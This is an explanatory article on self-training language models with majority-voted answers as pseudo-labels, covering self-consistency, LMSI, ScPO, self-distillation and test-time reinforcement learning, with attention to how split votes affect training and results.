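# Self-training on majority-voted answers and what happens to problems where the vote is split

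## Majority answers as training labels

Self-training on majority-voted answers is a way to improve a language model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, a program counts the final answers, and training then makes the most frequent answer more likely. Ordinary training on mathematics or science questions needs an answer key that people have to write and check, but this method uses the most frequent answer instead. A pseudo-label is an answer that the model produced and that training treats as correct, while a gold label is the reference answer known to be correct.

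The pseudo-label in this method is the majority answer, meaning the most frequent final answer among the model's samples for one question, even if it has less than half the votes. On easy questions, nearly all the samples agree and the label is rarely in doubt. The label is more doubtful when the samples disagree, and methods handle these questions differently. Some discard them. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) keeps them but takes fewer training examples from them. Test-time reinforcement learning, a later method that turns the vote into a reward, keeps them all.

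### Sampling and voting

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a setting called the temperature, which controls how varied the draws are. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time (greedy decoding), and the output hardly changes from run to run. At 0.7 or 1.0, it sometimes picks less likely tokens. Each token influences all the later ones, so two runs, called samples, on the same question can diverge early and end with different answers.

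On reasoning questions, the model usually writes out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought. Two correct solutions rarely share a sentence, so a program extracts the final answers and compares only those. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted their models to finish with the words "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number that followed. Voting therefore suits questions with short, fixed answers and not essays, which have no final answer to count.

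Wang and colleagues named the procedure self-consistency. It samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60, another placed the second stop at mile 45, and both got the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers.

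Majority voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was much smaller on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions (79.0% to 80.7%). Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that solution. This gave 74.1% on GSM8K, practically the same as a plain count. The model assigned its solutions similar probabilities, so only the repetition of an answer helped separate good answers from bad ones.

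### When the vote finds the correct answer

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability the model gives it. The vote therefore settles on the model's most likely answer, called the mode. If the correct answer is the mode, more samples make the vote more reliable. This holds even if the correct answer's probability is below one half, such as 0.3, as long as every wrong answer is less likely.

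The difference between "more than half" and "more than any other" is large in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. The correct answer took more than half the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45% because the wrong answers varied. Voting therefore raised accuracy from 27% to 45%, but accuracy improved little after about 64 samples, even though the correct answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems.

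The number of samples the vote needs depends on the lead, the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that with K independent samples, m possible answers and a lead of γ, the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)·e^(−Kγ²/2). With six possible answers, guaranteeing a probability of 95% takes 37 samples for a lead of 0.5 and about 590 for a lead of 0.125. The bound is conservative and real votes usually need fewer samples, but because the lead is squared, halving it still requires roughly four times as many.

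None of this helps when the most common answer is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes plurality voting as a "mode amplifier" because it removes sampling noise but leaves systematic error in place. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama. This is possible because the gain on one question can be larger than the loss on another. A question that the model gets right one time in five loses 20 points when the vote settles on a wrong option, while one that it gets right four times in ten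 can gain 60. These proportions probably do not carry over to stronger models on open-ended mathematics, since both models are small, Llama started close to guessing, and multiple choice gives wrong answers few options to spread across.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. The majority answer was correct in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared somewhere among the samples in 87.7%. So in 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong, the samples included the correct answer but the vote chose another. In the other 57%, the correct answer never appeared, so no other way of counting the same samples could have found it.

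### A split question and the terms that describe it

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem 16 times. Seven samples end in 72, which is wrong, five end in 84, which is correct, and the other four end in four different wrong numbers. A program that uses the majority answer as the pseudo-label will label this problem 72. The table gives the usual measures for this example.

| Term | Meaning | Value here |
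| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote share | Fraction of samples that give the majority answer | 7/16, or 0.44 |
| Answer entropy | How spread out the final answers are: −Σ p·ln p over the answers' shares p | 1.42 |
| pass@1 | Average accuracy of one sample | 5/16, or 0.31 |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k samples is correct | 0.78 for k = 4 |
| maj@k | Accuracy of the majority answer among k samples | 0 for these 16 |

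Papers also call the vote share the majority ratio, the match rate or the confidence. Answer entropy is zero when all samples agree and 2.77 when all 16 differ. The pass@4 figure treats 5/16 as the model's true chance of success on each attempt, so the chance of four failures in a row is (11/16)⁴.

A split vote is one with a low vote share, or one in which two or more answers have similar numbers of votes. The 7–5–4 question fits both descriptions, but a vote can fit only the first. If seven samples gave 72 and the other nine gave nine different numbers, the vote share would still be 0.44 and the answer entropy would be higher, at 1.92, but the majority answer would lead the runner-up by six votes instead of two. Neither vote share nor answer entropy measures the size of that lead.

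When the lead is narrow, the label also depends partly on chance. If the shares above were the model's true probabilities, 84 would get the most votes in roughly a quarter of fresh batches of 16 samples, and in about one in eight batches of 64. Extra sampling makes the label more stable, but in this case it also makes the label wrong more often, because the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Vote share is useful because it often tracks correctness. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. High agreement is decent evidence of correctness where the model is mostly competent, but much weaker evidence on harder material. Among the GPQA Diamond questions with the highest agreement, Bahuguna found that the majority answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6%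 for Llama. Llama did worse on these questions than on its low-agreement ones.

Token entropy is different from answer entropy. It applies the same formula to the probabilities of the next token, so it measures how uncertain the model is at one point in its writing. A model can have very low token entropy throughout and still split its votes. In Bahuguna's Qwen samples, even those that disagreed with the majority stated their answer with great confidence. In the median case, the chosen option letter was hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next most probable letter. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the answer follows almost automatically. The disagreement arises earlier, when samples start different lines of reasoning.

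### Pseudo-labels before language models

Training a classifier on its own guesses is a much older idea from semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have gold labels and many have none. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) adds to the usual training objective a penalty proportional to the entropy of the classifier's predictions on unlabelled examples, which pushes the classifier to commit to one class per example. This helps if the classes are well separated, and earlier theory had found that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap. Self-training, in which confident guesses become labels, is a special case of this objective. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applies a very simple version to neural networks. It treats the most probable class as the true one, recomputes it at every update, and slowly increases the weight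 of the unlabelled examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 gold labels, this reduced the error from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee argued that the procedure is equivalent to entropy minimisation, and the network's predictions on unlabelled digits did become more concentrated.

When wrong guesses become labels, a network fits its own mistakes, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 500 gold labels left an error of 52.44%. They reduced this to 13.68% by blending pairs of images and their labels and by including at least 16 gold-labelled images in every training batch of 100. With 4,000 gold labels the plain method reached 11.40%, so the damage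 was greatest where gold labels were scarce. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) used a confidence threshold instead, keeping a pseudo-label only if the network gave its top class a probability of at least 0.95. Few images meet this threshold early in training and more do later, which the paper describes as a natural curriculum. Language models can use a minimum vote share as a similar threshold, but training without an answer key has no gold labels to include in each batch.

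### From a label to a change in the model

Supervised fine-tuning is the more direct way to use a label. The trainer gives the model a question and a target text, which may be a person's solution or one of the model's own samples. For each token of the target, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, which is larger for less probable tokens, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total. This makes the whole target more likely, including its reasoning. This kind of fine-tuning uses only positive examples, so a sample that the trainer leaves out loses probability only indirectly, as the targets gain it.

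Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of target texts. The model writes several samples, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes some more probable and others less. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain that in policy-gradient methods, the size and direction of each change depend on the sample's advantage, which is its reward measured against a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares samples for the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's reward to get the group-relative advantage, then divides that by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference version.

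If the gold label for the 7–5–4 question is 84, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0, the mean reward is 5/16. Each of the five samples that end in 84 has an advantage of +11/16, and each of the other eleven has −5/16. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about +1.48 and −0.67. Training pushes the model towards 84 even though most samples gave a different answer. If all 16 samples had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

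## Fine-tuning on majority-voted solutions

In 2022, Huang and colleagues showed that a large model, PaLM-540B, could improve by fine-tuning on its own majority answers. They called the method LMSI, for "Language Model Self-Improved". They gave the model only the questions from six training sets: GSM8K, DROP (numerical questions about a passage), ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science and common sense), and two parts of ANLI, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another.

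### From votes to training examples

The model answers each question 32 times at a temperature of 0.7, with a few worked examples in the prompt. A program finds the majority answer and keeps only the samples that reached it, including their reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20%. Two samples reach $108, while a third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96. Both $108 solutions become training text. The program also keeps solutions that reach the majority answer through faulty reasoning.

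The program then writes each kept solution in four formats. Two train the model to write the full reasoning, one with worked examples in the prompt and one without. The other two train it to give only the answer, again with and without worked examples. A question on which all 32 samples agree therefore gives 128 training examples. Huang and colleagues mixed the formats so that the model would not overfit to one style of prompt. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps, with 32 training examples per step.

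### What the model gained

Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, both for a single solution and for a vote (figures in percent).

| Benchmark | Single solution, before | Single solution, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
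| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

On GSM8K, a single solution from the trained model was almost as accurate as a majority vote over the original model's solutions, and on OpenBookQA and both parts of ANLI it was more accurate. Training therefore gave single solutions much of the benefit of voting. Voting still helped after training, but it now worked best at a temperature of 1.2.

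Huang and colleagues trained one model on all six datasets together and evaluated it on tasks it had not trained on. The largest gains came on ANLI-A1 (68.8% to 79.2%) and MNLI (72.0% to 81.8% on one of its two test sets), which closely resemble the ANLI questions in the training data. The gains were smaller on the three tasks they considered significantly different from the training data: 3.2 points on AQUA (algebra word problems), 2.5 on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and 1.0 on RTE (which also tests whether one statement follows from another).

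Most of the improvement depended on the reasoning text. When Huang and colleagues trained only on the two formats that gave answers without reasoning, single-solution accuracy on GSM8K reached 61.6%, compared with 73.5% for all four formats and 56.5% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the smaller PaLM-62B on the large model's solutions raised its GSM8K accuracy from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above that of the 540B model before fine-tuning.

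UL2, a smaller and weaker public model, gained much less from training on its own solutions. Its single-solution accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.1% on GSM8K and fell from 35.9% to 35.4% on ANLI-A2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to model size. Poor labels are another likely reason, because UL2's majority votes were right on only 6.4% of GSM8K test questions. If its votes were about as accurate on the GSM8K training questions, more than 90% of its pseudo-labels for them were wrong.

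### Fewer examples for a split vote

Huang and colleagues filter solutions within each question but set no agreement threshold on the original questions. Every question with a majority answer therefore stays in the training data, however few votes that answer has. The paper's wording invites the common misreading that the method discards questions with split votes, since the abstract refers to "high-confidence" answers and the method section refers to filtering.

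The number of examples a question contributes depends on how many votes its majority answer receives. A majority answer with 30 of 32 votes gives 120 examples, and one with 14 votes gives 56. The question from the previous section, on which seven of 16 samples answered 72 and five gave the correct 84, would also produce 56 examples if the same proportions held over 32 samples, and all of them would end in the wrong answer, 72. A low vote share therefore reduces a question's influence on the model relative to other questions, but its examples all train the model towards the same answer.

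Huang and colleagues did drop questions in one side experiment, where the model wrote the questions itself. They showed it sets of real GSM8K questions from a pool of ten, had it write more, and kept only the new questions with a highly confident answer. Training on these raised single-solution accuracy to 66.2% and voting accuracy to 78.1%, less than training on the real questions did. The paper does not explain why only generated questions needed this filter. A sensible reason is that a split vote on a generated question may mean that the question leaves out a necessary fact and has no answer, whereas a split vote on a human-written question usually means that it is hard for the model.

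The misreading has affected experiments. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) used LMSI as a baseline and described it as following the 2022 recipe. But their version kept only problems with a vote share of at least 0.5, which removed 27 of their 83 training problems, so its result is evidence about a filtered variant of LMSI.

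### Is a lower weight enough?

Huang and colleagues argued that wrong majority answers would do little harm because they would usually have few votes and so contribute few examples. On the GSM8K training questions, they found that the accuracy of the majority answer matched its vote share well, so answers with more votes were more often correct.

Suppose vote share matched accuracy perfectly, so that answers with a share of 0.9 were correct 90% of the time. A question with a share of 0.5 would give 64 examples and be wrong half the time, for an average of 32 wrong examples. A question with a share of 0.9 would give about 115 examples and be wrong 10% of the time, for an average of about 12. The weighting therefore shrinks the problem, but three questions with strong agreement would still produce roughly as many wrong examples as one evenly split question, and most questions in an easy dataset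 have strong agreement.

A wrong answer with high agreement also enters the training set at nearly full weight: a mistake with 29 votes gives 116 examples, as many as a correct answer with 29 votes. How often this happens depends on the model and the material, and the plot covers one model on grade-school arithmetic. On the graduate-level science questions that Bahuguna studied, nearly half of Qwen's majority answers were wrong even where agreement was highest, so the weighting would offer little protection there.

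Huang and colleagues did not train a version with a threshold, or one that gave every question the same number of examples. Their results show that the full method worked for PaLM-540B, but not how much the weighting contributed.

### Preference pairs and the vote margin

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), Prasad, Yuan and colleagues tested both a threshold and a vote-based weight. Their method, ScPO, trains the model on pairs of its own solutions. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. The preferred solution is chosen at random from those with the most common answer, and the rejected solution from those with the least common answer. The mathematics experiments used pairs only from problems where the most common answer got at least half the votes. When the model is very consistent, all eight solutions may have the same answer, so Prasad and colleagues drew eight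 more at a temperature of 1.2 to find a different one.

Each pair has a weight equal to its vote margin, w = (V⁺ − V⁻)/k, where V⁺ and V⁻ are the votes for the preferred and rejected answers and k is the number of samples. The training loss for a pair is

−w · log σ(β · [log(M(y⁺)/M₀(y⁺)) − log(M(y⁻)/M₀(y⁻))]) − (α·w/|y⁺|) · log M(y⁺)

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected solutions, M is the probability the model being trained assigns to a solution, and M₀ is the probability it assigned at the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and α and β are constants. The first term is the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs. It falls when the preferred solution gains probability relative to the rejected one. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred solution, divided by the solution's length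 |y⁺|. LMSI has no counterpart to y⁻ because it never trains directly against a losing answer.

The 7–5–4 question would fail the threshold, since 7/16 is below one half. Without a threshold, its pair would have a solution ending in 72 as the preferred one and a solution with one of the four single-vote answers as the rejected one, with a weight of 6/16. The correct answer, 84, would be in neither solution, because the method pairs only the most and least common answers. If the votes split 14 to 2 between two answers, the answer with two votes is always the rejected one. If that answer is correct, the model trains against it with a weight of 0.75.

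Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds of training on Llama-3 8B, adding problems that the model had generated. Accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A similar method that used gold labels to choose the pairs reached 64.3% and 20.3%, so working without the labels lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 18.1%. Two samples rarely matched on a whole grid, so the first round on ZebraLogic required only two matching answers out of 16.

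Their LMSI baseline reached 56.7% on GSM8K and 17.0% on MATH. In the first round on MATH, it trained on about 600 of the 6,700 original problems, the same number as ScPO, so it seems to have used the same vote filter. If it did, this is a second comparison with a stricter method than the one Huang and colleagues described.

Weighting by vote margin slightly improved single-answer accuracy. Setting every weight to 1 lowered first-round accuracy from 61.0% to 58.5% on GSM8K and from 17.4% to 15.9% on MATH. In the second round, the differences were about one point. With an eight-sample vote, however, the unweighted model was one point ahead on MATH after the second round.

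The threshold had a less regular effect. Prasad and colleagues trained four first-round models on MATH with different minimum vote shares.

| Minimum vote share | Votes needed out of 8 | Training pairs | Preferred minus rejected accuracy (points) | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6,700 | 18 | 15.44 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2,400 | 44 | 16.34 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,800 | 57 | 17.36 |
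| 0.7 | 6 | under 700 | 68 | 14.76 |

A threshold of 0.1 filters nothing out, since every answer has at least one of the eight votes. The model trained at that threshold still gained a point over the untrained one (14.46%). Requiring half the votes added 1.9 points, and requiring six of the eight lost almost all of the gain, although those pairs were the cleanest. Prasad and colleagues suspected that fewer than 700 pairs were too few for a model of this size. Sampling error on the 5,000 test problems is about half a point for each figure, so the peak at 0.5 is fairly credible, but the step from 0.1 to 0.3 is less so.

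Two features of this experiment limit what we can conclude about filtering. Training used the vote-margin weight throughout, so even without a threshold, split votes had little influence, and ties between the preferred and rejected answers had none. Prasad and colleagues also chose the threshold and the best checkpoint using a development set with gold answers, so someone without an answer key could not have found the peak this way.

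### Thresholds in later work

Raising the vote threshold makes the labels cleaner but also shrinks the dataset, and the MATH experiment cannot separate the two effects. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) controls for dataset size by comparing filtered data with a random sample of the same size. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning for a three-class biology task, and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, was trained on it. The smaller model reached an accuracy of 0.52 with all the data, 0.48 with a random tenth and 0.57 with the tenth that passed an uncertainty filter, so filtering raised accuracy by nine points at equal size. A plain vote threshold in self-training may help less, because these labels came from a stronger teacher and the filter combined agreement between samples with a measure of how predictable the text was.

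On a small training set, a vote threshold can leave very few examples to train on. Gkountouras and colleagues applied both fine-tuning methods to Qwen3-4B on 83 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, and tested on the same problems. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 66.5% with their filtered LMSI and to 66.4% with ScPO. ScPO loses problems where the vote is too split and problems where it is unanimous. Here, 27 problems failed the threshold and another 44 had unanimous votes, which left 12 pairs. These results are weak evidence about fine-tuning on thousands of problems.

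Gkountouras and colleagues also tested a threshold on their own method, CANON, which instead uses self-distillation, meaning that the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. A frozen copy of the model is given one majority solution as a reference and computes next-token probabilities at every point in the model's ordinary samples. Training moves the model, which does not see the reference, towards those probabilities. CANON reached 76.5% with all 83 problems and 72.1% with only those that had a vote share of at least 0.5. Repeated runs varied by about 0.3 points, so the drop is not noise. But the model was tested on the same problems used for training, so the threshold removed some of the test questions from its training. This probably makes the threshold look more harmful than it would on new problems.

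The threshold excluded the problems on which the method improved accuracy most. Across three models and several benchmarks, accuracy rose by 17.6 points on problems with a vote share between 0.2 and 0.4, by 8.0 points on those below 0.2, and by only 1.0 point on those above 0.8, which had little room for improvement.

The opposite results for ScPO and CANON may come partly from how each uses the label. Direct fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a wrong solution, while self-distillation only gives it to the copy of the model as a reference. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on questions and answers that Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, had generated itself. It replaced a growing fraction of the answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the original model scored 37.5%.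 With direct fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 38.8% with no answers replaced to 35.4% with half replaced and 33.1% with three quarters replaced. With self-distillation, it fell only from 42.7% to 40.8% with three quarters replaced. A threshold can therefore help direct fine-tuning more than self-distillation, although the model may resist planted errors more easily than mistakes it makes consistently.

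Sick and colleagues then added two filters to self-distillation. The first required the model to reach the same answer again in a fresh attempt and after rewording the question, which raised accuracy from 42.7% to 45.4%. The second discarded questions on which every sample already agreed with the generated answer, which added another 2.3 points. The first filter again applied to questions the model had written, where an unstable answer can mean the question is badly posed.

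Other self-distillation methods use different rules to select problems. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) skips unanimous problems and those with a vote share below 0.5. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) keeps any problem on which two of ten samples agree. The first rule would exclude the 7–5–4 question, while the second would keep it.

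A threshold of one half does not guarantee improvement either. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small vision-language model lost accuracy when trained repeatedly on its own majority answers, with seven samples per question and a threshold of 0.5. The paper suggests that the samples were too similar, so agreement reflected the model's biases and each round reinforced early mistakes. The paper did not test another threshold, so this explanation remains a guess. In *Better, Faster* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning several Qwen2.5 models on majority answers brought an average gain of 6.14%, slightly less than fine-tuning on gold labels.

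Removing split votes is most harmful when the model is supposed to learn from the uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how confident it was, using agreement among ten samples as the target. With the low-confidence examples filtered out, the targets hardly varied and the training failed. In a single follow-up training run without the filter, the model's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

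## Reinforcement learning with the majority vote as reward

Fine-tuning on majority answers trains a model to imitate solutions it has already written. Reinforcement learning can instead use the votes as a reward, which also lets training directly reduce the probability of the losing answers. The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). TTRL sets no agreement threshold, so it trains on every question, however split the vote.

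"Test-time" means that the training questions are also the test questions. Zuo and colleagues train the model on a benchmark's questions without the gold labels, then measure its accuracy on those same questions. The resulting scores are therefore not comparable with those of a model that has not trained on the questions.

### One training step

For each question, a TTRL step works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 samples, at a temperature of 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models already trained to reason at length, and 0.6 for the others.
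2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 samples and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. GRPO compares the 32 rewards with their mean and updates the model.

Voting over 64 samples makes the label steadier, and updating on only 32 saves computation. When the question comes up again, the updated model generates 64 new samples and the program takes a new vote, so the pseudo-label can change during training. Huang and colleagues' 2022 method, by contrast, fixed its labels before training began. Zuo and colleagues trained for 10 passes over MATH-500, 30 over the AMC problems and 80 over AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition.

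On the earlier 7–5–4 question, the seven samples ending in 72, the wrong majority answer, get a reward of 1 and the other nine get 0. GRPO converts these rewards into an advantage of +1.13 for each of the seven and −0.88 for each of the nine, including the five correct samples. If the gold label had set the rewards, each correct sample would have had an advantage of +1.48.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. On MATH-500, PPO and PRIME followed nearly the same accuracy curve as GRPO. The training settings mattered more. On AIME 2024, runs with an unsuitable temperature or batch size failed, and the model's token entropy stayed high throughout those runs.

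### What TTRL gained

The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training. Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
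| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, or from about four of the 30 problems to twelve. It seems repeatable, as the project's code page, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), lists three more runs that reached 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7% with greedy decoding (13, 13 and 14 problems). Models that started with almost no correct answers gained little. Mistral-Nemo, for example, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

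Gains were much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points there. The drop may be noise, since it amounts to fewer than three of the 198 questions. But the model started at 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a majority vote carries little information when the answers are close to guesses.

Training on one benchmark also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the others, so the model did more than memorise answers to its training questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy curve came close to that of the same model trained on the test questions with their gold labels.

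The trained models also did better than a majority vote over the original model's samples. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a maj@64 of 66.4% on MATH-500, according to results from Zuo and colleagues cited in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). After training, a single sample was right 83.4% of the time and maj@64 reached 85.2%. If the model had only learned to give its original majority answer to each question, its accuracy would have stopped at 66.4%, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right during training.

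### How much of the gain is reasoning?

Some of the improvement on MATH-500 probably comes from better formatting and shorter answers. In other evaluations with standard prompts and settings, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 64% on MATH-500, compared with 46.7% here. From that higher starting score, TTRL's gain is about 19 points instead of 37, and the original maj@64 of 66.4% is easier to beat than it seems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found underreported starting scores in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they examined. They argue that training may partly have taught the models to handle the evaluation format.

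They also quote results from *Spurious Rewards*, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.5 points on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards and 28.8 with gold labels, but also 21.4 with random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that gains from random or incorrect rewards appear mostly in Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, also the benchmarks where TTRL did best. TTRL's gains on other model families are therefore more informative. They are smaller but still substantial, with Llama-3.1-8B gaining 15.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.0 on AMC.

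Zuo and colleagues also split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately.

| Level | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain (points) | Mean length before (tokens) | Mean length after (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 45.4 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 40.0 | 2,121 | 672 |
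| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 26.2 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 16.8 | 1,751 | 985 |

The gain shrinks as the problems get harder, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the model's limited knowledge of the harder material. Wrong labels probably contribute too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

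The solution lengths suggest another reason. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those at levels 2 to 4, so difficulty cannot explain its low score there. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and many probably rambled or hit the 3,072-token limit before giving a usable answer. Training cut the average to 624. Learning to stop and state an answer helps a lot when the model can already solve the problem, which is more often the case with easy problems.

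### The same reward on large training sets

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward for ordinary training, with separate questions for training and testing, and called the method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). At each step, the current model generates 32 samples for each of 16 questions, and SRT uses all 32 for both the vote and the update. SRT excludes samples without a readable answer from the vote, and drops a question only if none of its samples has one. Training with gold labels already needs about this many samples, so the vote requires no extra sampling.

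Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 mostly competition-style problems from the DAPO collection. They measured pass@1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems that the model had not trained on. With each training set, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With the MATH and AIME training sets, SRT matched the peak accuracy of training with gold labels, within statistical uncertainty.

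On the harder DAPO set, SRT improved as quickly as gold-label training at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the accuracy that gold-label training eventually reached. Accuracy then fell as the model collapsed. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse within the same training budget.

The early match is less surprising because the two rewards overlap so much. When the majority answer is correct, the pseudo-label is the same as the gold label, so every answer gets the same reward under both methods. As Wilson and colleagues point out, the two updates can differ only through questions where the majority is wrong. If most majorities in the training set are right, the model gets nearly the same training signal from either reward.

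Recomputing the labels at every step may matter less than the TTRL results suggest, but the evidence is mixed. Shafayat and colleagues also trained against fixed labels, taken from the original model's votes before training. Accuracy was comparable to SRT's, and training was more stable. Zuo and colleagues had credited recomputed labels with part of TTRL's success, since a better model produces better votes. Wilson and colleagues' measurements on a different model support that view. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but they produced an update that captured far less of the gold-label update.

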